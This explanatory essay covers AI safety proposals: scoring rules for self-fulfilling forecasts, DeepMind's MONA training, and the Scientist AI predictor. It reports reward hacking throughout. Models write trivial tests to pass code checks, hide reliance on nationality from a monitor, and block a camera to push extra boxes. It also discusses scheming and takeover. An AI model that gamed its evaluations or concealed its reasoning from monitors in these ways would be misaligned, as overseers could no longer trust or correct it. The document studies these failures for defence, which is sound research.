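The first part of the penalty measures how far the announcement is from the true chance, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Announcing 0.5 gives a penalty of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while announcing 1 gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The forecaster scores better by announcing 1 because making the city more predictable lowers the penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

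A logarithmic score, the kind used to train language models to predict text, gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong. The forecaster therefore avoids 0 and 1, but its best announcement is still about 0.835 or 0.165. Announcing 0.835 makes the true chance about 0.70.

This distortion serves the forecaster's own score, so it is not goal leakage. The squared-error forecaster has no preference between announcing 0 and announcing 1, and therefore no preference about whether the city survives. If it had picked up an investor's preference for the city to thrive, it would always choose 0.

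A shorter horizon doesn't remove the incentive. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the outcome could be known within a day. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among them to minimise its expected error would avoid 60 per cent but have no preference between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail.

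### How far scoring rules can help

The classical theory of scoring rules never guaranteed honest forecasts when the forecasts themselves can affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes they can't, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every scoring rule that makes honesty strictly best when forecasts do not affect outcomes, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast does not have the highest expected score. This can happen even when a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the outcome probabilities. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability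 of 0.

If the city's true chance were 0.3 + 0.4q, the self-consistent announcement would also be the best one, but only because it is exactly 0.5. If the true chance were 0.24 + 0.2q, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.3, but the best announcement would be about 0.23, which would make the true chance about 0.29. With this weaker influence, the forecaster would still distort its answer, but only by about 5 percentage points.

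Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, drawing the forecast's influence at random. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. They describe errors above 5 to 10 per cent as common in this simple setting.

For questions with two outcomes, a score can be designed to bring the best forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But how much accuracy matters to the forecaster then varies enormously, and it may matter far more near a probability of two-thirds than near one-half. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast that close for every kind of influence within a given limit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail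 to deter manipulation, but constructs a simple class of rules that does in a model of two-outcome questions with audits.

### Whether good predictors come to pursue goals

These calculations assume a forecaster that looks for the announcement with the best expected score, accounting for its own influence. Training might or might not produce such a forecaster. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine, is a standard reference for this worry in AI safety.

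*Predictors as Agents* describes one way this could happen. Researchers might ask a powerful predictor how a new hire or a research direction would turn out, and then act on the answer. A capable enough predictor will learn that its predictions affect the outcomes, so to be accurate it will have to find a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people act on it. In a complicated world there will probably be several such forecasts, with different scores. If the predictor picks the one with the best score, it is also choosing among the futures they describe.

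A predictor may not need a detailed model of itself to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic that models most things roughly and adds detail only where this improves its predictions, so it might have only a rough, outside view of itself. The post argues that believing in "superpredictors" could still lead the machine to make such prophecies.

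A broader argument is that prediction problems are difficult and varied, which favours general methods. One of the most general is to consider the options and choose the one whose consequences best serve a goal. The best predictor might therefore contain a system that works this way, with accuracy as its goal. In training, it can pursue that goal only by predicting well. Once people act on its forecasts, it could also use them to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

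The usual reply is that developers fit predictors to past data, which no prediction can change. A language model in pretraining predicts text that people have already written. If it shifts probability towards a word that would make the rest of the text easier to predict, it doesn't change the text and only makes its prediction of that word worse.

Developers may also retrain a predictor on events that its own forecasts have influenced, but ordinary fitting treats each new batch of data as given. Suppose they use a forecaster on many cities like the one above, with outcomes that arrive quickly, and its first forecast is 0.9. People then abandon 74 per cent of the cities, so the retrained forecaster gives 0.74. The next rounds give about 0.64 and 0.59, and the forecasts approach 0.5. A forecaster that optimised its score by accounting for its influence on outcomes would instead move from 0.9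 to 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated fitting and gradient descent lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, without favouring the one that scores best. Which forecast they reach depends on the starting point. In the bank example, repeated fitting ends at 10 per cent if the first forecast is slightly below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it is slightly above. Forecasts can therefore still help to cause a bank run even though no part of the process is designed to cause one.

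This is a strong reply to the claim that fitting a model to data rewards it for influencing outcomes, but it doesn't settle what goals the trained system has. A goal-directed system that detected it was in training would predict just as well as a harmless one.

Defenders of the reply argue that training builds systems in small steps. A system just beginning to plan would sometimes mistake training for deployment and make a prediction less accurate to influence the world, which would have no effect during training. Training would then correct it, and the system could learn to drop such plans more easily than to hide them. Defenders add that countless other systems also fit the training data, such as one that predicts well in training and crashes as soon as anyone uses it, so a good training record gives no particular reason to expect a schemer. Opponents respond that a weak system may never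 think of influencing the world, so training would have nothing to correct until the system was capable enough to hide its plans. They also argue that generality makes goal-directed systems more likely than arbitrary ones, but nobody in this exchange offers a proof.

The reply seems most convincing when developers train only on recorded data, because the forecaster can't affect outcomes that have already happened. Nobody has records from 2100, so developers would have to use older questions, such as forecasts for 2020 that someone could have made in 1950, and hope that the skill carries over.

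It is weaker if developers test whole forecasters in the world and keep the best. Suppose they try two in separate but similar groups of cities. One always announces the self-consistent 0.5 and loses 0.25 points per city on average. The other always announces 1 and loses 0.20. The developers will keep the second forecaster, which drove people out of its cities, even if neither forecaster had any goal.

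## Training on one step at a time with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes training agents one step at a time. After each action, an overseer judges how much the action is likely to help later, and the agent receives that judgement as its reward straight away, much as the panel contract pays a forecaster today for a view about 2100. Later outcomes never change the reward.

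Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want, and it is multi-step when it takes at least two actions that work only in combination. For example, an employee who wants to steal from a warehouse might first volunteer to do the stocktaking, to help hide the theft. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but this fails when a system's plans are too complicated for anyone to notice the problem.

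### From an overseer's ratings to a training objective

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents (2014). Christiano imagined a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't try to work out which outcome Hugh would like best. An action therefore has to look good to both of them, so his decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less able.

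Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be fairly mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, and Hugh will soon notice. But a system with a slightly wrong goal for the world has a reason to hide the error.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a safe detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 whenever the bridge is sound, because it takes only a few minutes longer, Arthur takes the detour.

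MONA turns this idea into a training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and later rewards, while one-step training sets the discount factor γ to 0. An agent trained on the immediate reward alone would rarely learn a long task, because the early steps usually earn nothing by themselves. MONA therefore adds a second reward, so that in state s training favours the action a with the highest value of

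rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is non-myopic approval, the overseer's present estimate of how much the action improves later prospects.

Developers can let the agent complete whole episodes, then split them into single steps before updating the network. A reward at step 2 then reinforces only the action at step 2. Rewarding each step isn't enough if later rewards also reinforce earlier actions, because the agent then learns to make each step look good while setting up a high reward at the end.

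Shah, the senior author, described how this might work for an agent that uses a computer. The overseer approves or disapproves of each step, which might be a hundred clicks long, without waiting to see whether the whole task succeeds. If the task is to book a table at a restaurant, an inattentive overseer might approve of opening the menu. The overseer would then probably approve of going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

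### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to show how this training changes an agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something that counts toward its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each of these states leads to a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of these states.

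Under MONA, an action still affects all the later states, but their rewards don't count towards the objective for that action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step the agent has an incentive to control only the next state and the two parts of that step's reward, the immediate reward and the approval. On the first step of a 50-step task, that means one state and one reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control 50 of each.

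LCDT removes causal links from the agent's model when the agent makes a decision, but MONA does not. A MONA agent can know that blocking a camera at step 1 would make theft easier at step 20, but it gains nothing at step 1 from making the theft easier.

The agent still has an incentive to control the approval it receives, so it may try to make a bad action look promising. The theorem is also about the training objective, so it can't show that a trained network has adopted that objective.

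### Two experiments with language models

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary training and MONA gave the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. This setup imitates work that people can evaluate only with help from the system that did it.

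The experimenters kept 500 of their 1,149 problems for evaluation. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, which change the order of the data and the random choices in the model's output.

Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as judged by high-quality tests that the model hadn't written. After about 500 training steps, a model trained in the ordinary way answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

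Returning the list unchanged saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016, so the cheat earned slightly more reward than an honest answer. Ordinary training also reinforced the easy tests that made the cheat possible. Under MONA, the model was rewarded separately for writing correct tests and for passing whatever tests it had, so it got no extra reward in the first step for making the second easier. Models trained with either method tried the cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

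In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, seeing only its own summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The experimenters built the data so that cash flow agreed with the supposedly right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality agreed with it 100 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most

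0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Across five seeds, models trained in the ordinary way scored well above this limit, which they could do only by using nationality. MONA models scored about 0.4. The monitor's average penalty for both stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary models' reward fell sharply, while the MONA models' reward hardly changed.

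In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so models earned points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary models still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning it before this training began. If so, a model may hide what it relies on even when nobody has penalised it for being open.

They also checked whether this hack took two steps by giving the summaries to a copy of Gemini not trained on the task. Early on, the copy's decisions earned nearly as much as the trained model's, so most of the hack was in the summaries. By the end, the trained model earned about twice as much as the copy, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

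### A planner that always has the full model

In the language-model experiments, training could change both a model's knowledge and its goals. The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, comes closer to separating the two. An agent moves around a 16-square grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

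The agent plans by value iteration, a calculation that works back from future rewards. The experimenters varied how many steps of reward the calculation covered, where 1 step is MONA and 50 steps is ordinary reinforcement learning. At every setting, the agent has the full transition model and knows exactly where each move leads, so only its objective horizon changes. For the approval reward, they used the value of each position to a policy that does the task as intended.

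Some illustrative numbers show why the setting matters. Suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. Their total rewards are

intended route: 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94

blocking route: 2 − 15 × 0.01 = 1.85

A planner that counts all 50 steps blocks the camera. A one-step planner compares only the next moves. Moving towards the hole costs 0.01 and leaves the intended policy 5 moves from finishing. Moving towards the camera also costs 0.01 but leaves it 7 moves from finishing:

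towards the hole: −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94

towards the camera: −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92

The planner moves towards the hole. The 1.85 never enters the comparison, although everything needed to calculate it is in the model.

The results followed this pattern. With accurate approval, the one-step planner never learned to block the camera, and planners with longer horizons blocked it more often. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval, the planner needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The illustration suggests why. Approval for the two moves differs by only 0.02, so independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reverse their order about 44 per cent of the time. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any hacking.

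The experimenters also made the boxes partly see-through, so that blocking the camera could take up to three of them. The planner could safely look further ahead when this hack required more boxes. In practice, developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and will have to guess cautiously.

The same contrast appeared in a neural network trained by trial and error. A network that always blocked the camera at the start of training learned to stop under MONA. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for hacking, rather than only keeping agents from discovering how to hack.

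Camera Dropbox is the clearest evidence here that a long world-model horizon can coexist with a short objective horizon. But the experimenters set the objective horizon by hand, and when it is 1, the planner uses its model to look only one move ahead. The long-term information comes from the approval score, which someone else has calculated. An agent without an overseer would have to predict that score itself, which would require using its knowledge of the distant future.

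Under MONA, the one-step planner would apparently still push in the second box if the camera happened to be blocked and the box was already beside the hole, because doing so would earn 1 immediately. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent may stumble into a hack this way, but consider this much less dangerous than planning one. They also show that planning further ahead doesn't always earn more reward. In one small example, a one-step agent gets 91 while a two-step agent gets −91, because the route that looks best two steps ahead ends badly.

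### When approval depends on what happens

Someone who doubts the overseer's foresight might want to check an action's results before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that training no longer changed, and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval for the summary.

The reward hacking came back, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. A summary that gave no clue to nationality could earn at most 0.4 on average, while one that always led the copy to the right answer could earn 1. The agent no longer had an incentive to cooperate with its later self, but it still had the same incentive to influence the copy.

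The theorem doesn't rule this out, because approval now depends on a later decision. The objective covers one step, but the reward for that step includes the result of the next. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without using the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing it, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides what to approve | Main drawback |
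|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack's high reward without reporting the hack |
| Finish the task themselves, in a simulation or for real | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
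| Let the agent finish the task in a simulation | Allows any hack that works in the simulation |
| Let the agent finish for real and reward the result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it for their main language-model experiments. It lets the overseer approve of a plan without being able to produce one, much as a reader can recognise a good proof without being able to find it.

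### An overseer that has to learn

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a perfect solution to the task, which real overseers won't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this approval with a learned version. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second.

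| | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA with ideal approval** | 0% | 99.9% |
| **MONA with the best learned approval** | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the DeepMind team released. Heath ran the third for only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Most of Heath's results also come from a single seed.

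The agent trained with learned approval didn't hack, but it usually failed at the task, so it had little opportunity to. Heath makes this point and describes the result as undertraining. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also need examples that someone has sorted into hacks and intended behaviour. MONA is meant for cases where overseers can't reliably tell the two apart, so even a successful version of this experiment wouldn't solve the hardest problem.

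### Good plans that the overseer cannot see

An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from each position. The agent then picks the move that would be best if the expert played the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. If approval reflects the best possible play, the agent plays perfectly.

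But a system trained this way can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who disapproved of the move would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that one-step training requires the overseer to understand in advance how each action will help, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise a good result. He thought that if overseers had needed to understand the merits of every move, AlphaGo could have been delayed by years or decades.

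Shah replied that nobody can wait a hundred years to reward an action for its long-term effects, so someone has to predict them. He would rather rely on the overseer's predictions than on those of an agent that nobody yet trusts. AI assistance might also make the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo agreed that decades-long plans require prediction, but pointed out that many useful results arrive within minutes or weeks. For example, an overseer who must judge an email before anyone answers it loses the useful evidence that a reply would provide.

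Shah suggested in that exchange that the overseer could watch the whole episode and then rate each action separately. Ngo answered that this would bring back the incentive to manipulate, because if several actions together mislead the overseer about the final result, the overseer will approve of all of them. The loan experiment with the frozen copy later supported Ngo's argument, and MONA doesn't allow approval that is given after watching the whole episode.

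The loss matters less when a mistake would be harmful and hard to detect. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for existing systems, because developers could still usually catch and correct reward hacking.

### Hacks within a single step

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. For example, a chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty, rather than MONA, kept this from increasing the model's reward.

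Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are usually easier to check and can do less damage, so developers should use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. This is reasonable for weak systems, but a very capable one might do serious harm in a single step, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be to prevent that.

### Whether approval can be manipulated

Ngo also doubted that one-step training would prevent manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict where the story is going. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, and may be persuaded by it and approve the opening. If the prediction isn't that detailed, the overseer probably can't judge other complicated plans either, such as building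 a rocket that may depend on the agent choosing exactly the right bolts months before launch.

He supported this with a piece of mathematics. For any approval function M, a far-sighted agent will make the same best choices if its reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)

Suppose γ is 0.5, an action has an approval of 5, and the best action in the next state has an approval of 6. The reward for the first action is 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value it expects from the next action, 3, and so values the first action at 5, as the one-step agent does. The same reasoning about the distant future could therefore help an agent in either kind of training. Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, and didn't regard myopic cognition as the main benefit of such training.

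As Ngo noted, the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its own training. An agent that can raise its later rewards, as in the camera experiment, has a reason to do so under ordinary training but usually not under one-step training. Ngo thought real agents were unlikely to come across such opportunities by chance, because tampering with a training program is difficult. Blocking a camera on a 16-square grid is easy, so the camera experiment isn't evidence against his view. The coding experiment is somewhat stronger evidence against it, because the model found a way to weaken its own evaluation without anyone suggesting one.

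Shah's main defence was that small mistakes in approval are less dangerous than small mistakes in an ordinary reward. For example, an agent rewarded for points in a boat race drove in circles to keep collecting points. An overseer judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would require many separate judgements to go wrong in a consistent way. Ngo disagreed, arguing that an overseer who bases every judgement on the same expected outcome will make related mistakes.

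By the end, Shah thought they disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences, and Ngo broadly agreed. If an overseer can recognise an honest test or a fair summary directly, approval gives the agent much less to exploit. The overseers in the coding and loan tasks made simple judgements of this kind, so the experiments support Shah's view for tasks where such judgements are enough, but they don't cover anything like designing a rocket.

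### Goals that outlast the reward

MONA removes one reason for an agent to plan hacks, but the agent may have others. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may plan for the long term because of a character it acquired in other training, even though MONA never rewards such planning. A model might also use its single step to commit its later selves to a goal.

Steven Byrnes and Shah disagreed about how likely this is. Shah argued that even ordinary training rewards actions only over a limited period, currently a short one, so a secret attempt to gain power should appeal to an agent only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who had a thirty-year career plan.

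Shah accepted that training for short-term goals might accidentally produce long-term ones, and gave this as a reason to use MONA even where training periods are already short. But he thought the argument showed only that things might go wrong. Byrnes agreed, and edited his essay to say clearly that this concern was secondary. Another commenter expected training periods to grow to a year or even ten years, because many of the most valuable tasks depend on long memory.

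The child is a good counterexample to any strict rule that goals can't extend further into the future than past rewards did. But children also hear about careers from other people, so they don't learn to want them through reward alone. Language models similarly read about long-term plans during pretraining. Byrnes's example therefore gives the most reason to worry about goals that a model picks up outside reinforcement learning, which MONA does not remove.

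### Whether short-term systems are useful enough

Even if MONA reliably produced short-term goals, developers would have to find the resulting systems useful enough to build. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of the work needed to make AI safe doesn't require systems with long-term goals. Systems with short-term goals could write research papers, run short experiments, look for bugs and test security, while people consider the long-term effects.

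Carlsmith also thinks that short-term systems could help with long-term projects that people can't manage alone. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. They don't know how, but they can recognise a good next step. Their AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion and can't seize control of that reward. Its best strategy is then to suggest steps that lead towards the billion dollars, even though it doesn't care whether the person makes the money.

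Training on one step at a time with far-sighted approval partly answers Yudkowsky's argument that important far-sighted work needs a dangerous far-sighted system. Carlsmith accepts that the AI is using its abilities to shape the distant future, but it does so for a reward it gets now. If it learns to fool its user, it will probably produce a plan that looks good but fails, rather than one designed to take power.

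The answer depends on people being able to check the work. Carlsmith gives four reasons someone might remain pessimistic: some necessary tasks may be too hard to check, developers may not be able to give a system only short-term goals, someone could easily turn a powerful system with short-term goals into one with long-term goals, and systems trained directly on long-term results may work better.

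Carlsmith also sees strong pressure towards long-term goals. Companies want to be profitable next year, and even ordinary safety training is meant to make a model care about distant harm. A chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade. He therefore thinks developers may well train systems with long-term goals even if they could do the necessary safety work without such systems, and he considers them more likely to scheme.

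## A predictor trained without regard to the effects of its predictions

The short-term systems that Carlsmith describes still have goals. Scientist AI is a design for a system that would forecast the long-term future without having any goals for it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and others proposed it in 2025. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes more precisely its central part, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true.

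They think today's language models pick up unintended goals in two ways. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, and perhaps the drives behind it. Later training rewards the model for the effect of its answers on the people who rate them. Scientist AI changes both the training data and the training signal.

### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose a city councillor called Mara writes on her blog, "I want to run this country, and I'll do whatever it takes." A language model in pretraining would learn to predict each next word of the post, and so to write as Mara does. For the Predictor, a first stage called contextualisation turns the sentence into a record that Mara posted those words on her blog on a certain date, which is true even if she was joking. The Predictor would train only on the record.

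Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results enter the dataset as plain facts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them. A system trained on contextualised records, which present the claims as statements people have made, would learn more about those people without necessarily changing its view of the Earth.

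Whether Mara really wants to run the country is now a hypothesis for the Predictor to judge. The training target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

which is the probability of a statement y in context x, given the dataset Dₙ. The dataset has n records and stays fixed throughout training. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data arrive. It covers a vast range of possible causal models of the world and might favour those with short descriptions.

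Suppose 10 per cent of councillors like Mara want to run the country, and 30 per cent of those who do would write such a post, against 2 per cent of those who don't. The probability that she means it is then

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.625

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for the whole world, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the network's answers match the posterior on every question, but they don't commit to a particular objective. They call the resulting answers honest because only the data, the prior and the network determine them, but an answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong.

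A second network, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that bear on a question. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer has to include the hypothesis that the claim is true. The Predictor then judges each hypothesis and averages over the possibilities. If the question is whether Mara will stand for president by 2035, and the Predictor gives this a 40 per cent chance if she wants to run the country and 4 per cent if she doesn't, the answer is

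0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.04 = 0.265

If the Predictor's probabilities were consistent with one another, the average would be the same whichever hypotheses the Explainer chose. The choice matters because real networks are inconsistent, and reasoning through the right intermediate steps can improve an answer.

Mara's ambition may last for decades, and the forecast includes it as a cause of her behaviour, just as the investor's predictor included the investor's patience. Contextualisation is meant to keep the ambition in that role. This would close one route to goal leakage, because the Predictor is not rewarded for writing as Mara would.

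### The outer code and its guardrail

Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, determines which of its answers reach people. Suppose Mara has become president, and an adviser asks whether replacing the electoral commission would let her stay in office after losing an election. The Predictor puts the chance at 60 per cent.

Before releasing this answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor about a harm that the designers have specified, such as an illegal seizure of power. It asks for the chance of that harm if the adviser receives the answer, and the chance if the adviser doesn't. Suppose these are 3 per cent and 1 per cent. The guardrail compares their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

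ln(0.03 / 0.97) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.12

If the designers have set the threshold at 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns "noprediction". If the answer would raise the chance of a seizure only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, the difference would be 0.18 and the adviser would get the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a similar example, in which the scaffold withholds an answer about making a deadly toxin because giving the answer would carry a 30 per cent risk of harm.

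This rule assumes silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that silence can itself be risky, as it might be during an epidemic, and that such cases need a separate analysis.

### What training may not reward

As in the coastal-city example, accurate forecasting can give a system a reason to influence events. The proposed remedy is consequence-invariant training, which never favours a Predictor because of the effects its answers had on the world, or the effects anyone expects or wants them to have. This rule applies to the training objective, the procedure that updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

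In the earlier example, the developers compared forecasters by their scores after release and kept the one that drove people out of its cities. The rule would have prevented this, because under consequence-invariant training, developers compare saved versions using only the fixed dataset. They may add later events to the dataset as ordinary records for a future training run. Even if every training run obeys the rule, a company can still select for consequences more slowly, from one generation to the next, by keeping the designs whose forecasts did well after release and dropping the others.

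Fornasiere and colleagues call the training signal "myopic" because it concerns only the accuracy of the answer to the present question, given the available data. But like Demski's directionality, the rule restricts causal paths rather than time, and it doesn't shorten the world-model horizon. The Predictor's answers have to rely on the assumption that the causal laws behind past events also hold in the future, so it can apply what it learned from past floods to a question about the end of the century.

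The rule also has a mathematical version, which concerns relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Consequence-invariant training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, so it can't favour one of two futures that are equally likely under the prior. Bengio and colleagues prove that such relabelling doesn't change the Bayesian posterior.

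In their main example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of moving up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so the Predictor can influence the number and still be accurate. To steer the number towards 5, the Predictor would announce a high chance of moving up at every position below 5, including 3 and −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because it must behave the same way when up and down are swapped. If it announces 0.7 at 3, it must announce 0.3 at −3.

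The Predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which doesn't change when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Few outcomes that people care about have such an exact mirror image. An imperfect network will also almost certainly break the symmetry somewhere, so the requirement applies to the training process, not to the resulting Predictor.

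### Forecasting the effects of its own answers

A forecaster that ignored its influence on events would often be wrong. The Predictor therefore treats its released answer as an event in the world, and its training includes questions about what would happen if that answer were set to a particular value q. Causal theorists call setting the answer this way an intervention and write it as do(answer = q).

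Someone who observes a good forecaster announcing a 90 per cent chance that people will abandon a coastal city can infer that its sea wall is probably weak. If somebody intervenes to set the announcement to 90 per cent, the announcement is not evidence about the wall, but it can still affect residents and investors. An intervention can therefore change the Predictor's view of the future but not its view of the past.

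For the city whose true chance of abandonment was 0.2 + 0.6q, an accurate Predictor would answer 0.62 when asked about an announcement of 0.7. It doesn't choose between announcements. The scaffold does that, by looking for a self-consistent value, one that solves

q = Q(abandonment | do(answer = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. Here the solution is 0.5, not the 0 or 1 that would earn the best expected score. A barrier in training, like Hubinger's stop gradient, prevents the forecast effects of an answer from changing the answer itself.

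When there are several solutions, as in the bank-run example, the scaffold could follow a written rule to release the one with the least predicted harm, presumably the 10 per cent forecast. The rule still steers events towards the bank's survival, but people wrote it and can inspect it.

All of this requires accurate answers to questions about interventions, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem. Before the Predictor is first released, there can be no data on how people react to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a prediction changes the outcome, then adding the results to the dataset. It is unclear how well the lessons from these situations would apply to a bank or a city.

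### The safety bound

Training aims for the posterior, but any real network will fall short of it. The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor along the way. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as wrongly judging hundreds of steps in a takeover to be safe, or very large errors.

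The theorem sorts Predictors into bands according to their training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. It then states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band at random initialisation, before training. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band. Given both numbers, the proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands is too.

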